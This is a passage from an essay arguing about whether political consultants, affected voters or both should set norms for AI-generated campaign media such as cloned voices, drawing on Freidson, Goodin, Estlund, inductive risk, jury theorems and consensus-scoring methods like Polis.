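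The remaining argument is that professions have a motive to restrain their members. Freidson pointed out that most occupations cannot keep competitors out on their own, so they need the state to protect them. The state is unlikely to grant a monopoly unless it believes that members will use it in the public interest. Professions therefore promise to select people of good character or competence, teach them ethics and discipline those who abuse the public's trust. A member who breaks that promise endangers the privileges of the whole profession.

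A nobler version of the case appeals to the ideal of professional service. Brint, in *Professional Responsibility in an Age of Experts and Large Organizations*, quoted R. H. Tawney's view that what matters about professionals is that "they make health, or safety, or knowledge, or good government", whether or not they grow rich. He also recalled George Bernard Shaw's description of professions as a "conspiracy against the laity". Brint thought the ideal could influence how people work, but he doubted that it still had much influence in many professions. He and Charles Levy studied speeches by leaders of professional associations from 1875 to 1995. Until the Great Depression, the most common theme was the profession's service to civilization. By the last quarter-century of that period, membership concerns and internal business took up much more of the speeches.

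Some consultants worry about their profession's standing. One Republican in the AAPC survey feared that unregulated AI would destroy "the remaining credibility in our industry". But consulting lacks most of the features Freidson's account relies on. Consultants need no approved course of training, and anyone may compete with them, so they have no monopoly to lose.

Political consultants also have powerful clients. Freidson observed that when clients are few, sophisticated and well organized, they "will call many of the shots". He cited a study of Chicago lawyers by John Heinz and Edward Laumann, in which prestigious lawyers who served corporations had less power over their clients than neighborhood lawyers had over theirs. Candidates and party committees resemble the corporations more than the neighborhood clients. A consultant who refuses to make a deepfake may lose the account to someone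 who will make it.

AI content can reward the person who makes it. A Republican ad maker quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *Political Pros Weigh the Pros and Cons of AI* said that it gets attention and that "most press is good press", though the ad maker also advised some care. A Democratic consultant in the AAPC survey warned that without fines or suspensions from platforms, the side that is "most ruthless in making stuff up" would gain an unfair edge. Consultants can care about their profession's standards and still want outsiders to enforce them.

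An even bigger problem is that consultants owe their duties to candidates rather than to the voters those candidates want to persuade. A physician's client is usually the patient, so loyalty to clients protects the people the physician's work affects. A consultant could be completely loyal to a candidate and still mislead voters on the candidate's behalf.

If its premises held, the argument from standing would support practitioners' right to decide, because it gives a reason to trust them with power as well as facts. But the right would be conditional, since the state grants it in exchange for good conduct and can take it back. Medicine might meet those terms, though political consulting currently does not. Freidson warned that professions' claims are "rarely, if ever, matched by their actual performance", so legislators would want to see a profession's record before relying on its claims.

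### Popular preferences that should not become rules

Defenders of practitioners can also argue that some popular preferences would make bad rules, so someone has to be able to refuse them. If legislators had turned voters' dislike of synthetic candidate voices into a ban on all synthetic voices in political ads, Bobby Rush could not have used his restored voice in an ad to endorse a candidate.

The best-known example, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used an online game in which a driverless car with failed brakes must kill one group or another. The researchers varied nine factors, including the victims' age, sex, fitness and social status, and collected almost 40 million decisions from more than 2 million people. Averaged over the other factors, players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

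A year earlier, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had ruled this out. Its ninth rule prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. A member of the commission explained in Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?* that Germany's constitution already forbids discriminatory legislation.

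The commission consisted of appointed experts, not practitioners, so this was not a clear victory for professional judgment over public opinion. The transport minister appointed its 14 members, and a former constitutional judge led them. Most were academics or lawyers. Two worked for carmakers, and others included a Catholic bishop and the head of Germany's consumer federation. The commission also could not make law. It advised the government, and the Cabinet then adopted a plan to implement the results, as Traffic Technology Today reported.

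The German case therefore supports limiting what a majority can impose, but it gives no reason to let carmakers decide instead. Carmakers need limits too. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, participants in earlier research said a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally, but that they would rather buy one that put passengers first. A carmaker wanting to please its customers would be tempted to build that car. The commission's ninth rule also forbids people who create a traffic risk to sacrifice those who had no part in it.

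Engineers would still have plenty to contribute. The same rule forbids trading victims off against one another but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Lawyers and philosophers need engineers' help to work out what software could satisfy both clauses.

The public may not have disagreed with the commission about age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars. When respondents had to favor one group, their answers closely matched those in the Moral Machine study. When they could also choose equal treatment, about 80 percent chose it for children and elderly people.

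In a reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad's team objected that the equal-treatment option was more attractive partly because it left out the word "kill". They also had data from 585,531 players who had stated their preferences on sliders with equality at the midpoint, and these players still favored the young. But each slider started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices, which may have nudged the answers toward those choices, so the public's view on age remains uncertain.

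The evidence is clearer on social status. Players' choices in the game favored high-status characters, but on the sliders they mostly preferred equal treatment. A rule based on the game choices would have enforced a bias that the players rejected. Asking the public better questions would fix that mistake without handing the decision to practitioners.

Awad and colleagues thought policymakers could depart from public opinion, but said that those who reject the public's strong preference for sparing children have to explain why. They also thought neither engineers nor ethicists should settle the matter alone. By the same reasoning, a legislature that allowed disclosed synthetic voices over most voters' objections would owe those voters an explanation, and the fact that about half of consultants consider the practice ethical would not be enough.

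## The case for letting affected publics set the norms

Some people think voters should take part in the decision because they hear the cloned voices and then live under whoever wins the election. On this view, voters deserve more than an explanation after a legislature has overruled them.

### Why being affected might earn a say

Robert Goodin's defense of the all-affected principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) starts from the problem of deciding who belongs to a democratic group before it votes on anything. The group can't settle this by voting, because that vote would need its own list of voters. The choice still matters to whether the group is democratic. If any electorate were as democratic as any other, Rhodesia under white minority rule would count as a democracy.

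Most countries base their electorates on nationality, which usually reflects a shared territory or history. Goodin, a political philosopher, argued that this seems reasonable because people who live close together or share a past tend to affect one another's interests. When they don't, sharing a territory gives them little reason to decide things together. He concluded that the electorate should include everyone whose interests a decision affects. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he added that when two people each care what the other does, both can often do better by taking the other's preferences into account, and giving both a vote on enforceable rules is one way to do that.

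A rival view, the all-subjected principle, lets the people bound by a rule decide it. This would favor consultants, because a rule on synthetic voices binds people who make ads but not listeners. Goodin answered with the example of a government's fishing quota, which binds only its own fishermen but affects other fishermen too. Similarly, a code that allows cloned voices places no duty on voters, but they get the calls. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argued that the all-subjected principle needs the all-affected principle as a supplement, and may be best understood as part of it.

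Consultants also get a say under the all-affected principle, because a ban on synthetic voices could cost them money. But voters vastly outnumber them, so if everyone has one vote, the voters will in effect decide.

Having a say can also mean something weaker than a vote. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray included speaking at a public meeting, joining a protest, and making decision makers review how their choices affect people. They noted that many philosophers apply the principle to companies and associations as well as governments. A consultants' association could therefore satisfy a weak version by hearing from voters before it wrote its code, but anyone who wants voters to set the norms needs the stronger version.

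### Who counts as affected

Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided. If a state bans cloned voices, consultants lose business, and if it allows them, voters get the calls. Giving a vote only to the people affected by the chosen option would require knowing the outcome before the vote. Goodin therefore counted everyone whom any possible option could affect.

That solves the logical problem, but almost anything could be an option. Goodin accepted that the principle would ideally give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world" (quoted in Lagerspetz 2015, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*), though he agreed that nobody could run such a system. Lagerspetz objected that people had wanted to use the principle to draw boundaries between groups of voters. If the ideal has no boundaries, it gives little help in choosing among the imperfect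 ones that are feasible.

Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposed a narrower test that includes only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This works fairly well for campaign media. A Georgia rule on cloned voices would foreseeably affect the people whom Georgia campaigns try to reach, most of whom can already vote in Georgia. People elsewhere might see a deepfake that spreads online, and a Senate race in Georgia can change national policy, so it isn't entirely clear who counts as affected, but it is no less clear than for most state laws.

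Another way to narrow the principle is to count only certain interests. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, tied it to people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. A fake recording that misleads a voter about a candidate just before an election plausibly damages the voter's interest in self-government. An AI-written fundraising email probably doesn't, even though about half of voters object to such emails. So if Warren's followers read "affected" more narrowly, voters would have a say over fewer of the uses they object to.

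### Knowing better and being in charge

David Estlund (2007) argued in *Democratic Authority* that knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give someone authority over them. By that reasoning, consultants wouldn't be entitled to set the norms for AI in campaigns even if they knew more about it than voters.

The philosopher Estlund granted that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more than others about which ones are better. But he argued that it doesn't follow that those people should rule, because something has to connect expertise with authority. He called this inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he compared it to arguing that because I am right about what the law should be, I should rule.

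Estlund used religion to test the principle that those who know best should be in charge. Even if the pope does know God's will, atheists may reasonably doubt it, and most people would think it wrong to coerce them on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Estlund inferred that a justification for authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. He excluded crazy or vicious views, such as a belief that one's own race should rule others.

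A voter can reasonably doubt that consultants are the best judges of which synthetic voices are acceptable, if only because consultants earn money from making them. On Estlund's account, that doubt is enough to deny consultants authority, even if they are right.

People who reject Estlund's test can reach the same conclusion another way. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority has to make up for some weakness in the person who obeys, and that it fails if obeying brings very similar problems. Consultants disagree about disclosed fake testimonials, so a voter who can't judge AI ads well would first have to choose which consultants to trust. The voter would need much the same judgment to make that choice as to judge the ads.

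The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out in his exchange with Estlund that Estlund's question can also be put to voters. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan said that majorities often want to boss people around. Economists who stop a majority from imposing a tariff, for example, protect consumers from being bossed. Caplan also thought that if it is arrogant to give orders because one knows better, it is more arrogant to give them without knowing better. A majority that banned disclosed synthetic voices would be giving orders to consultants and taking the ads away from any voters who liked them.

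In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that majorities boss people and that some bosses are legitimate. He argued that fairness alone can't justify the majority's authority, since a coin flip is also fair and nobody thinks one could justify a tax law. Democratic decisions bind people partly because the process tends to do better than chance, he argued, much as a jury's verdict binds even when the jury is wrong. More accurate procedures may exist, but they would require everyone to accept that some citizens are wiser than others. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan said this argument came very close to a circular defense of democracy.

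Caplan has a point, since a consultant may find majority rule no more acceptable than voters find rule by consultants. Estlund's best reply is that an equal vote doesn't require the consultant to concede that anyone else is wiser. But this supports elections and legislatures, in which consultants vote too, and gives no special authority to an opinion poll. Unlike jurors, most people who answer a survey about synthetic voices haven't heard evidence or argued about the question before they decide.

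### Deception and consent

A synthetic voice can deceive a voter, who may then choose a candidate because of words that nobody said. The consultant who made the voice knows it is synthetic, so the voter has a claim that the consultant lacks. Losing a useful tool does harm the consultant, but that is a different kind of complaint from being deceived.

Estlund observed that a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent and only secondarily from the doctor's skill. Political consultants have the consent of the candidates who hire them, but voters haven't consented, and can't consent to a cloned voice they aren't told about. Criticizing John Locke's idea that people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits, Estlund wrote, "You cannot consent to something without realizing it." By the same reasoning, voters don't consent to a cloned voice by answering the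 phone.

But a claim against being deceived is different from a claim to make the rules. Each voter has the claim against deception individually, so if 80 percent of voters enjoyed fake calls, they couldn't waive the other 20 percent's complaint. *Defining the demos*, a critique of the all-affected principle, proposes limiting what decision makers may do to other people instead of giving everyone affected a vote. On that basis, a legislature or even a professional association could forbid undisclosed fakes without letting voters write the rule, though it would still need to ask voters what fools them.

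Disclosure changes the case, because a listener who hears and understands a label knows what the voice is. But a label doesn't give people a choice about hearing the voice when the two arrive together, as they do in a television ad. Other uses allow a choice. Someone who opens Clark Dean's chatbot has chosen to talk to it, and the FCC's consent rule gives people a choice about AI calls to their cellphones. Where campaigns can ask each person, individual consent has an advantage over a majority vote, because people who like the technology can accept it and others can refuse.

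When campaigns can't ask each person for consent, a shared rule has to decide what is acceptable, even if that rule allows everything. But people's inability to opt out doesn't by itself justify a ban. Viewers can't opt out of ominous music in an attack ad either, and requiring everyone's consent would end most political advertising. The lack of consent matters more when something else is wrong with the ad, such as deception or the use of a person's voice without permission.

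This makes the voters' claim strongest on undisclosed fakes, which most consultants also reject. It is weaker on ads that synthesize a candidate's own voice with permission and a clear label, although the two groups seem to disagree most about a use close to this one. A legislature should count the preference of a voter who dislikes such an ad, but that voter can't say the ad misled anyone. That changes if many people miss the label, because they are no better informed than if the ad had none.

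### What affected people know

Affected people may also know things that experts don't. *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, by the sociologist Brian Wynne, draws on interviews with the Cumbrian sheep farmers whom Collins and Evans discussed. In May 1986 rain dropped radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on their hills, and scientists said it would have negligible effects. On June 20 the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, but at the end of that time they extended it indefinitely.

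The forecast failed because the scientists had relied on observations from alkaline clay soils, which trap caesium. The hills have acid, peaty soil, where plant roots can take up the caesium again and pass it back to the lambs. Scientists advised farmers to keep their animals until the levels fell, and some who did so lost money. Restrictions on sheep from the affected uplands lasted 26 years, according to Nisbet in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

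The farmers did foresee another failure, though not the problem with the soil. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce contamination, scientists spread it on fenced plots and kept sheep there. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition inside a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the trials for the reason the farmers had given. Officials made a similar mistake during Cumbria's foot-and-mouth epidemic in 2001. A local interviewee in *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* recalled them searching by helicopter in May for half a million sheep that weren't there, because their figures came from June, when farms have many more lambs.

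The farmers knew about fences and sheep because they farmed, not because the fallout affected them. In this respect they resemble consultants, so their case also supports listening to practitioners. It doesn't extend easily to voters, most of whom have no comparable craft.

Wynne's account of how the farmers judged the scientists fits voters better. The farmers looked at whether predictions came true, whether the experts admitted mistakes, and whom the experts worked for. They also remembered the secrecy after a 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear site, later called Sellafield, and many suspected the caesium had come from there. Scientists insisted that the mix of isotopes pointed to Chernobyl, but they later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from there. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Farmers who blamed Sellafield for all of the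 caesium were wrong, but their distrust of the official account was reasonable.

Voters can judge campaigns in a similar way, because they know whether they mistook an AI voice for the candidate's and how they felt when they found out. A consultant who measures only whether an ad won support would miss this. A campaign also shouldn't assume that voters accept its AI calls just because few complain. Wynne found that many farmers kept their doubts private, partly because relatives and neighbors worked at Sellafield and partly because they felt unable to argue with experts.

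*Woolly thinking in the field*, a skeptical Times Higher Education review of the book containing the farmers' story, noted that local people in the book's studies had great trouble understanding the science and generally distrusted experts. That is compatible with Wynne's findings. People can be right about the fence and wrong about the source of the caesium, so their authority on one question shouldn't carry over to the next. Wynne's study supports asking voters how a synthetic voice affects them, but it doesn't show that they can predict how a labeling law will work.

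### What publics say about who should decide

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States who should develop AI rules. The survey, conducted in December 2025, used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between pairs of options whose features vary at random. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature affects people's choices without asking them to explain those choices.

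Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposed regulations, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, come from government authorities or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, but chose proposals from governments only about 3 points more often than those from firms.

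Those 3 points slightly understate the preference for government proposals, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals came from the same kind of author. When a government proposal faced one from firms, it would have won about 53 percent of the time, which is still a mild preference. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States favored governments, while Brazilians leaned slightly toward firms and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, respondents overall had no clear preference.

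The experiment did not include the options of having a professional association write the rules or having the people affected vote on them directly, so a preference for government over technology firms is only indirect evidence about consultants and voters. The experiment does suggest that people care much more about what a rule is for than about who writes it. Consultants in the AAPC survey were also fairly evenly split on whether industry or government should lead. The two questions are too different to measure the gap between consultants and the public, but the groups seem to disagree less about who should decide than about disclosed voices.

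In May 2026, Verasight asked Americans how much say they felt they had in the way companies and government develop and regulate AI. Forty-nine percent said "not at all" and 30 percent "not much", which comes to 78 percent after rounding. Seven percent said "very much". The question didn't cover whether they wanted more say, and one person among hundreds of millions might truthfully answer "not much" about any national policy. Still, Fung and Gray described a modest use of the all-affected principle as an early warning that somebody should investigate when a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it. The Verasight result is a reason to investigate, though it can't show that voters should have the final word.

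Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI supported regulating it more. Some critics would say that people shouldn't have more influence over a technology they barely understand, but this finding is evidence that demand for rules doesn't come mainly from ignorance. The study measured knowledge with a three-question quiz, including one question on deepfakes, so it identified people with some basic knowledge but few real experts. The finding also concerns regulation in general, so it doesn't show whether voters who object to AI transcripts know what they are objecting to.

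Estlund was cautious about such quizzes, because parents who do badly on tests about raising children may still raise them well. But he conceded that shared prejudice can make a majority less accurate than a coin flip. How much voters need to know depends on what they are judging. Someone can know very little about voice cloning and still know that she doesn't want a machine to call her pretending to be her senator, but her ignorance matters a lot if she is judging whether a detection tool works. In either case, she might change her mind if she knew more.

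### Majorities and the people most affected

The majority may also be the wrong group to ask. Lagerspetz imagined a decision that affects a thousand people but not a million others. If everyone votes, the million can outvote the thousand despite having nothing at stake. Goodin thought this was harmless, because people with no interest in the outcome would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replied that people also vote because of prejudice, mistaken ideas about their interests, and a wish to control how others live.

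Lagerspetz is more convincing on campaign media. Most voters will never have their voice cloned for an attack ad, and they may enjoy one that mocks a politician they dislike. If voters decided the norm by majority, Chuck Schumer's objection to the video of him would count as a single vote. Some philosophers would give people power in proportion to their stakes, but a right not to be impersonated would protect Schumer without any weighing of votes.

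The opposite worry is that a majority may ban something harmless or useful. Goodin answered that the all-affected principle determines only who votes on matters that should be put to a vote. Other principles must determine which matters those are, and he thought there was a private sphere in which majorities may not interfere. Courts partly decide how far political speech has similar protection, but a defender of affected publics can in principle accept such limits. Voters would then set the norms for synthetic media only within the limits of free speech protections.

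A majority could still do harm within those limits, since a tool that most voters dislike may be valuable to a few. Giving everyone a veto wouldn't solve this because, as Estlund pointed out, vetoes would favor the status quo whether or not it was just. He put more hope in voters who aim at justice rather than their own interests. Such voters might dislike synthetic voices and still make an exception for Bobby Rush's restored one. The voters who objected to disclosed synthetic voices were answering a general question, so a legislature can't assume they would object to his.

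## The case for dividing the decision between them

A legislature that wanted to allow ads like Rush's would need to find out how many viewers miss the notice that a voice is synthetic, then decide how many misled viewers are too many. Some people would divide these jobs, giving practitioners' judgments the most weight on what a use of AI does and the affected public's the most weight on whether its risks and deceptions are tolerable.

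The philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended a similar division, in which citizens choose a society's aims and specialists work out the means. A critical blog post, *values only voting* (2017), quotes him as saying that judging the means takes "an immense amount of social science" and detailed factual knowledge. He thought citizens in general could learn all this only if society gave up the division of labor.

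It makes more sense to divide the questions about each use than to divide the uses themselves, because nearly every use raises both kinds of question. Leaving drafting to consultants and synthetic voices to voters would be simpler to administer. But consultants would then decide whether AI may write fundraising emails, even though about half of voters object to it. Voters would set the labeling rules for synthetic voices, which would be useless if nobody knew what labels achieve.

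### Facts with values mixed in

The standard objection is that facts and values don't separate so cleanly. Suppose a consultant tests a label on some listeners and has to report whether it works. No test is conclusive, so she has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends partly on how bad a wrong answer would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, to argue that scientists should also consider the consequences of error when they choose methods, describe data and interpret results.

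How sure someone must be that the label works before allowing the ads depends on a value judgment. Let q be the probability that the label works, H the harm of allowing the ads if it doesn't, and B the harm of banning them if it does. Allowing the ads has an expected harm of (1 − q)H, and banning them has an expected harm of qB, so allowing them is better when q is greater than H/(H + B). Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad will allow the ads if the label is more likely than not to work. Someone who thinks misleading voters is four times as bad as losing a harmless ad will want to be more than 80 percent sure. The two could agree about the test results and still disagree about whether the label "works".

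This suggests the reply that the consultant should report q and let others supply H and B. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, defends two older objections along these lines. Richard Jeffrey held that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Isaac Levi held that deciding how to act presupposes value judgments, but deciding what to believe doesn't.

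The reply works for the final step, but by then the consultant has already decided whether to count a listener who notices the label but forgets it by election day, and whether to play the ad in a quiet room or on a phone in a noisy one. Those choices can change q a great deal, and a consultant who sells synthetic ads may be tempted to make them in her own favor.

Still, this is mostly a reason to involve the public earlier. Before the test, voters or their representatives can say what they would count as being misled and which mistakes worry them most. Consultants can then describe a realistic test. Values influence what the test measures, but they don't determine the result. For example, once everyone has agreed to count the listeners who can repeat the label a day later, nobody's preferences affect the count.

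### How much each judge of fact should count

Practitioners disagree with one another about facts, and voters know some things that practitioners don't. For yes-or-no questions, there is an exact way to weigh both groups' answers. Nitzan and Paroush (*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, 1982) and Shapley and Grofman (*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, 1984) studied how a group whose members differ in ability can be right as often as possible.

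Suppose the question is whether most listeners will notice a certain label. Assume that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, that each judge is right with some probability p whichever answer is true, and that the judges err independently. A judge with p = 0.8 says "yes" 80 percent of the time if the true answer is yes, and 20 percent of the time if it is no. Her "yes" is four times as likely when the true answer is yes, so it multiplies the odds of yes by four. In general, a judge's answer multiplies the odds in its favor by p/(1 − p).

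Because the judges are independent, their factors multiply together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each judge should get the weight

w = ln(p/(1 − p))

and the group should choose the answer with the larger total. A judge with p = 0.8 has a weight of 1.39, and one with p = 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. Three of the weaker judges add up to 1.22, so the stronger judge outweighs them, but four add up to 1.62 and outweigh her. Both results are close. When she disagrees with three of them she is right 54 percent of the time, and when she disagrees with four she is right 44 percent of the time. Someone who guesses at random gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the best use of that person's answer is to reverse it.

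Weaker judges can be worth including even alongside much better ones. Shapley and Grofman gave the example of five judges, two of whom are right 90 percent of the time and three of whom are right 60 percent of the time. The group is right 90 percent of the time if it follows one of the best judges, and 87.7 percent of the time if it takes a majority vote. It is right 92.7 percent of the time if votes are weighted so that the two best judges decide whenever they agree and the other three break the tie by majority when they don't.

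The formula requires an estimate of each judge's p. Shapley and Grofman suggested using track records or, failing that, having experts rate one another. Peer ratings seem less suitable when the experts all sell the same product, but track records are feasible for campaign media. Researchers could ask consultants and voters to predict how many people will notice a label, then play the ad to a sample of listeners to check their predictions.

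The formula favors practitioners less than one might expect. If a consultant has p = 0.8 and voters have p = 0.6, four voters are enough to overrule her. On these assumptions, a large poll would beat any panel of consultants, even on questions of fact. But this requires people to make their mistakes independently, which is a strong assumption.

### Shared training and shared interests

People can make the same mistake without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent in the relevant sense, because voters may have relied on the same evidence, concepts or methods. If one voter is wrong, the others are then more likely to be wrong too.

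If five consultants, each with p = 0.8, independently conclude that a label works, their combined weight is 6.93, enough to outweigh 17 voters with p = 0.6. But if all five are repeating the result of the same vendor's test, their answers contain only one piece of evidence, with a weight of 1.39, and four independent voters outweigh them. Most real cases fall in between. Dietrich and List argued in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels rely on a single body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding more experts who have read it won't help.

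A shared interest also pushes everyone's mistakes in the same direction. Suppose that consultants who sell synthetic ads call them harmless 95 percent of the time when they are harmless, and 50 percent of the time when they aren't. These consultants are then only 1.9 times as likely to say "harmless" when it is true as when it is false, so that answer should get a weight of 0.64. They are 10 times as likely to say "harmful" when it is true as when it is false, so that answer should get a weight of 2.30. The right weight now depends on what the consultant says, and an admission against interest counts for much more than reassurance. By this reasoning, legislators should pay close attention to the two thirds of consultants who told the AAPC that they had experienced problems with the accuracy or reliability of AI output.

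Voters aren't independent either. Lundberg (2017) listed common information, culture and ideology among the things that weaken independence, and voters may share all three. If a thousand people fear cloned voices because of one news story about a scam, their fears might add little evidence beyond the story itself.

In extreme cases, agreement can even be a bad sign. Shapley and Grofman imagined three judges, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. Such cases are rare. For ordinary ones, Shapley and Grofman proposed sorting people into blocs that tend to make the same mistakes, estimating each bloc's reliability, and weighting blocs instead of people. A legislature that did this would probably learn more from one good listener test, run by someone who doesn't sell ads, than from asking another hundred consultants.

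### Power in proportion to stakes

None of this is a method for deciding whether a risk is tolerable. The formula applies only when an answer can be correct or incorrect, and Nitzan and Paroush assumed that group members share the same objectives and differ only in ability. But consultants want to win elections for their clients, while voters want, among other things, not to be fooled.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, proposed that when interests conflict, each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning how much difference the options make to their interests. They used "interests" broadly, to cover how well someone's life goes, so stakes aren't only financial, and feeling strongly about a decision isn't enough to give someone a stake in it.

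They offered three justifications for weighting votes by stakes. First, when stakes are very unequal, equal votes can disrespect those with the most to lose by leaving them at the mercy of people who hardly care. Second, people have more control over their own lives if they have more say in the decisions that affect them most. The third is a theorem about results. In an invented example, a campaign wants to clone an opponent's voice for a joke ad without permission. Fifty viewers would each gain 1 unit, and the opponent would lose 60. The ad wins 50 to 1 if votes are equal, but loses 60 to 50 if they are weighted by stakes.

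The weighted vote gives the better total because the votes for an option add up to its gains and the votes against it add up to its losses. Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved this for any pair of options, assuming that people vote in line with their interests. They also showed that the measure of stakes can give extra weight to people who are badly off. A vote is still necessary because the size of someone's stake doesn't show which option they prefer. Stakes have to be measured separately for each pair of options. A consultant might lose a lot of business if the law bans cloned voices instead of requiring a label, but care little whether the label lasts three seconds or five.

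Brighouse and Fleurbaey refused to give experts extra votes for their technical knowledge, because knowing how to achieve a goal doesn't give someone a better understanding of other people's interests or a wish to advance them. They thought experts could properly gain influence by giving reasons that persuade voters, and they made an exception for groups whose members all want the same thing, where the better informed might deserve more power. Their position fits well with a division between facts and values. Consultants can persuade voters that a label works, but if they fail, they have only the votes their stakes give them.

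However, someone has to decide that the opponent's loss is 60. The opponent has an incentive to say 600, and the campaign will say it was only a joke. Small errors also matter when many people are involved. Suppose a ban would cost a thousand consultants 1,000 units each, and cloned calls would cost 2 million voters about half a unit each. The consultants have the larger total stake if the true figure for voters is 0.4, but the voters do if it is 0.6. I doubt that anyone could measure a voter's annoyance, or the damage to her interest in an honest election, that precisely. Consultants' losses show up in their accounts, so a legislature that counted only what was easy to measure would favor the consultants.

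Brighouse and Fleurbaey thought a theory of justice should determine how to measure stakes, and they favored a broadly egalitarian one. But people also disagree about justice, so whoever chooses the theory has already made much of the decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey didn't claim to have a ready-to-use method, and said it was often enough to know roughly who had more at stake.

A rough version of this division can work for campaign media. The law could let people refuse to have their voices cloned and leave the rest to ordinary voting. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly explained individual rights as full control over matters in which only one person has a stake. A cloned voice also affects listeners, but it usually affects the person impersonated most.

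### Combining the two groups' approval

A legislature that can't measure stakes might instead measure what share of each group accepts a use, and combine the two figures. It could count everyone as a single group or average the two groups' shares.

Another method comes from Polis, an online platform on which people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Its score rewards statements that every group tends to accept. Polis informed a national policy on ridesharing in Taiwan, and Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used its score to choose principles for a language model. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For each group, one calculates

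(agree + 1)/(votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results together. The added 1 and 2 set a group's figure to one half before anyone has voted, and they make little difference once a few hundred people have.

The table compares these methods on three invented uses, with an assumed 200 practitioners and 1,500 members of the public, close to the sizes of the AAPC and voter surveys. It also includes Remesh, a similar platform that scores a statement by its approval in the group that likes it least.

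| Method | Use A: 90% of practitioners accept it, 20% of the public | Use B: 60% of each group accept it | Use C: all practitioners accept it, 43% of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting heads | 28% | 60% | 50% |
| Averaging the groups | 55% | 60% | 72% |
| Polis score | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Remesh score | 20% | 60% | 43% |

Every method ranks use B above use A, but the margins vary widely. Counting each person equally puts A far behind because the public is so much larger. But if practitioners made up more than 57 percent of respondents, A would win, which could easily happen in an open online consultation if a trade association emailed its members. Averaging the two groups' results prevents this by fixing each group's share at half. A then loses by only 5 points, but a few hundred consultants get as much say as the entire electorate.

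The Polis score for B is twice the score for A. Because the score multiplies the groups' figures, it is very hard for one group's support to make up for another's opposition. If all 200 practitioners opposed a use, their figure would be 1/202, so the score could not rise above 0.005 even if everyone else supported it. Even a group of 10 could keep the score below 0.09 if all its members opposed the use. Practitioners and the public therefore both have something close to a veto. A use accepted by 20 percent of practitioners and 90 percent of the public would get the same 0.18 as use A.

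A veto's usefulness depends on the default that follows it. Suppose participants vote on banning each use, and everyone who doesn't accept a use wants to ban it. The ban on use A then scores 0.08, the product of support from 10 percent of practitioners and 80 percent of the public. Neither allowing A nor banning it gets a good score, so A stays legal if it was legal before. This favors the status quo, as Estlund said of vetoes in general. The Polis score is good at finding rules that both groups would accept, such as a ban on undisclosed fakes, but it can't settle cases where they strongly disagree.

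More surprisingly, use C gets a higher Polis score than B, even though most of the public rejects C and most people in both groups accept B. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this feature of the score with two groups that make up 70 and 30 percent of participants. If 60 percent of each group approve a statement, it scores 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group approves but only 43 percent of the larger one does, overall approval is still 60 percent, but the score rises to 0.43. A united profession could benefit from this. The Remesh score doesn't have this problem, because full support from practitioners can't make up for the public's 43 percent. It seems the safer choice for rules about what practitioners may do to other people.

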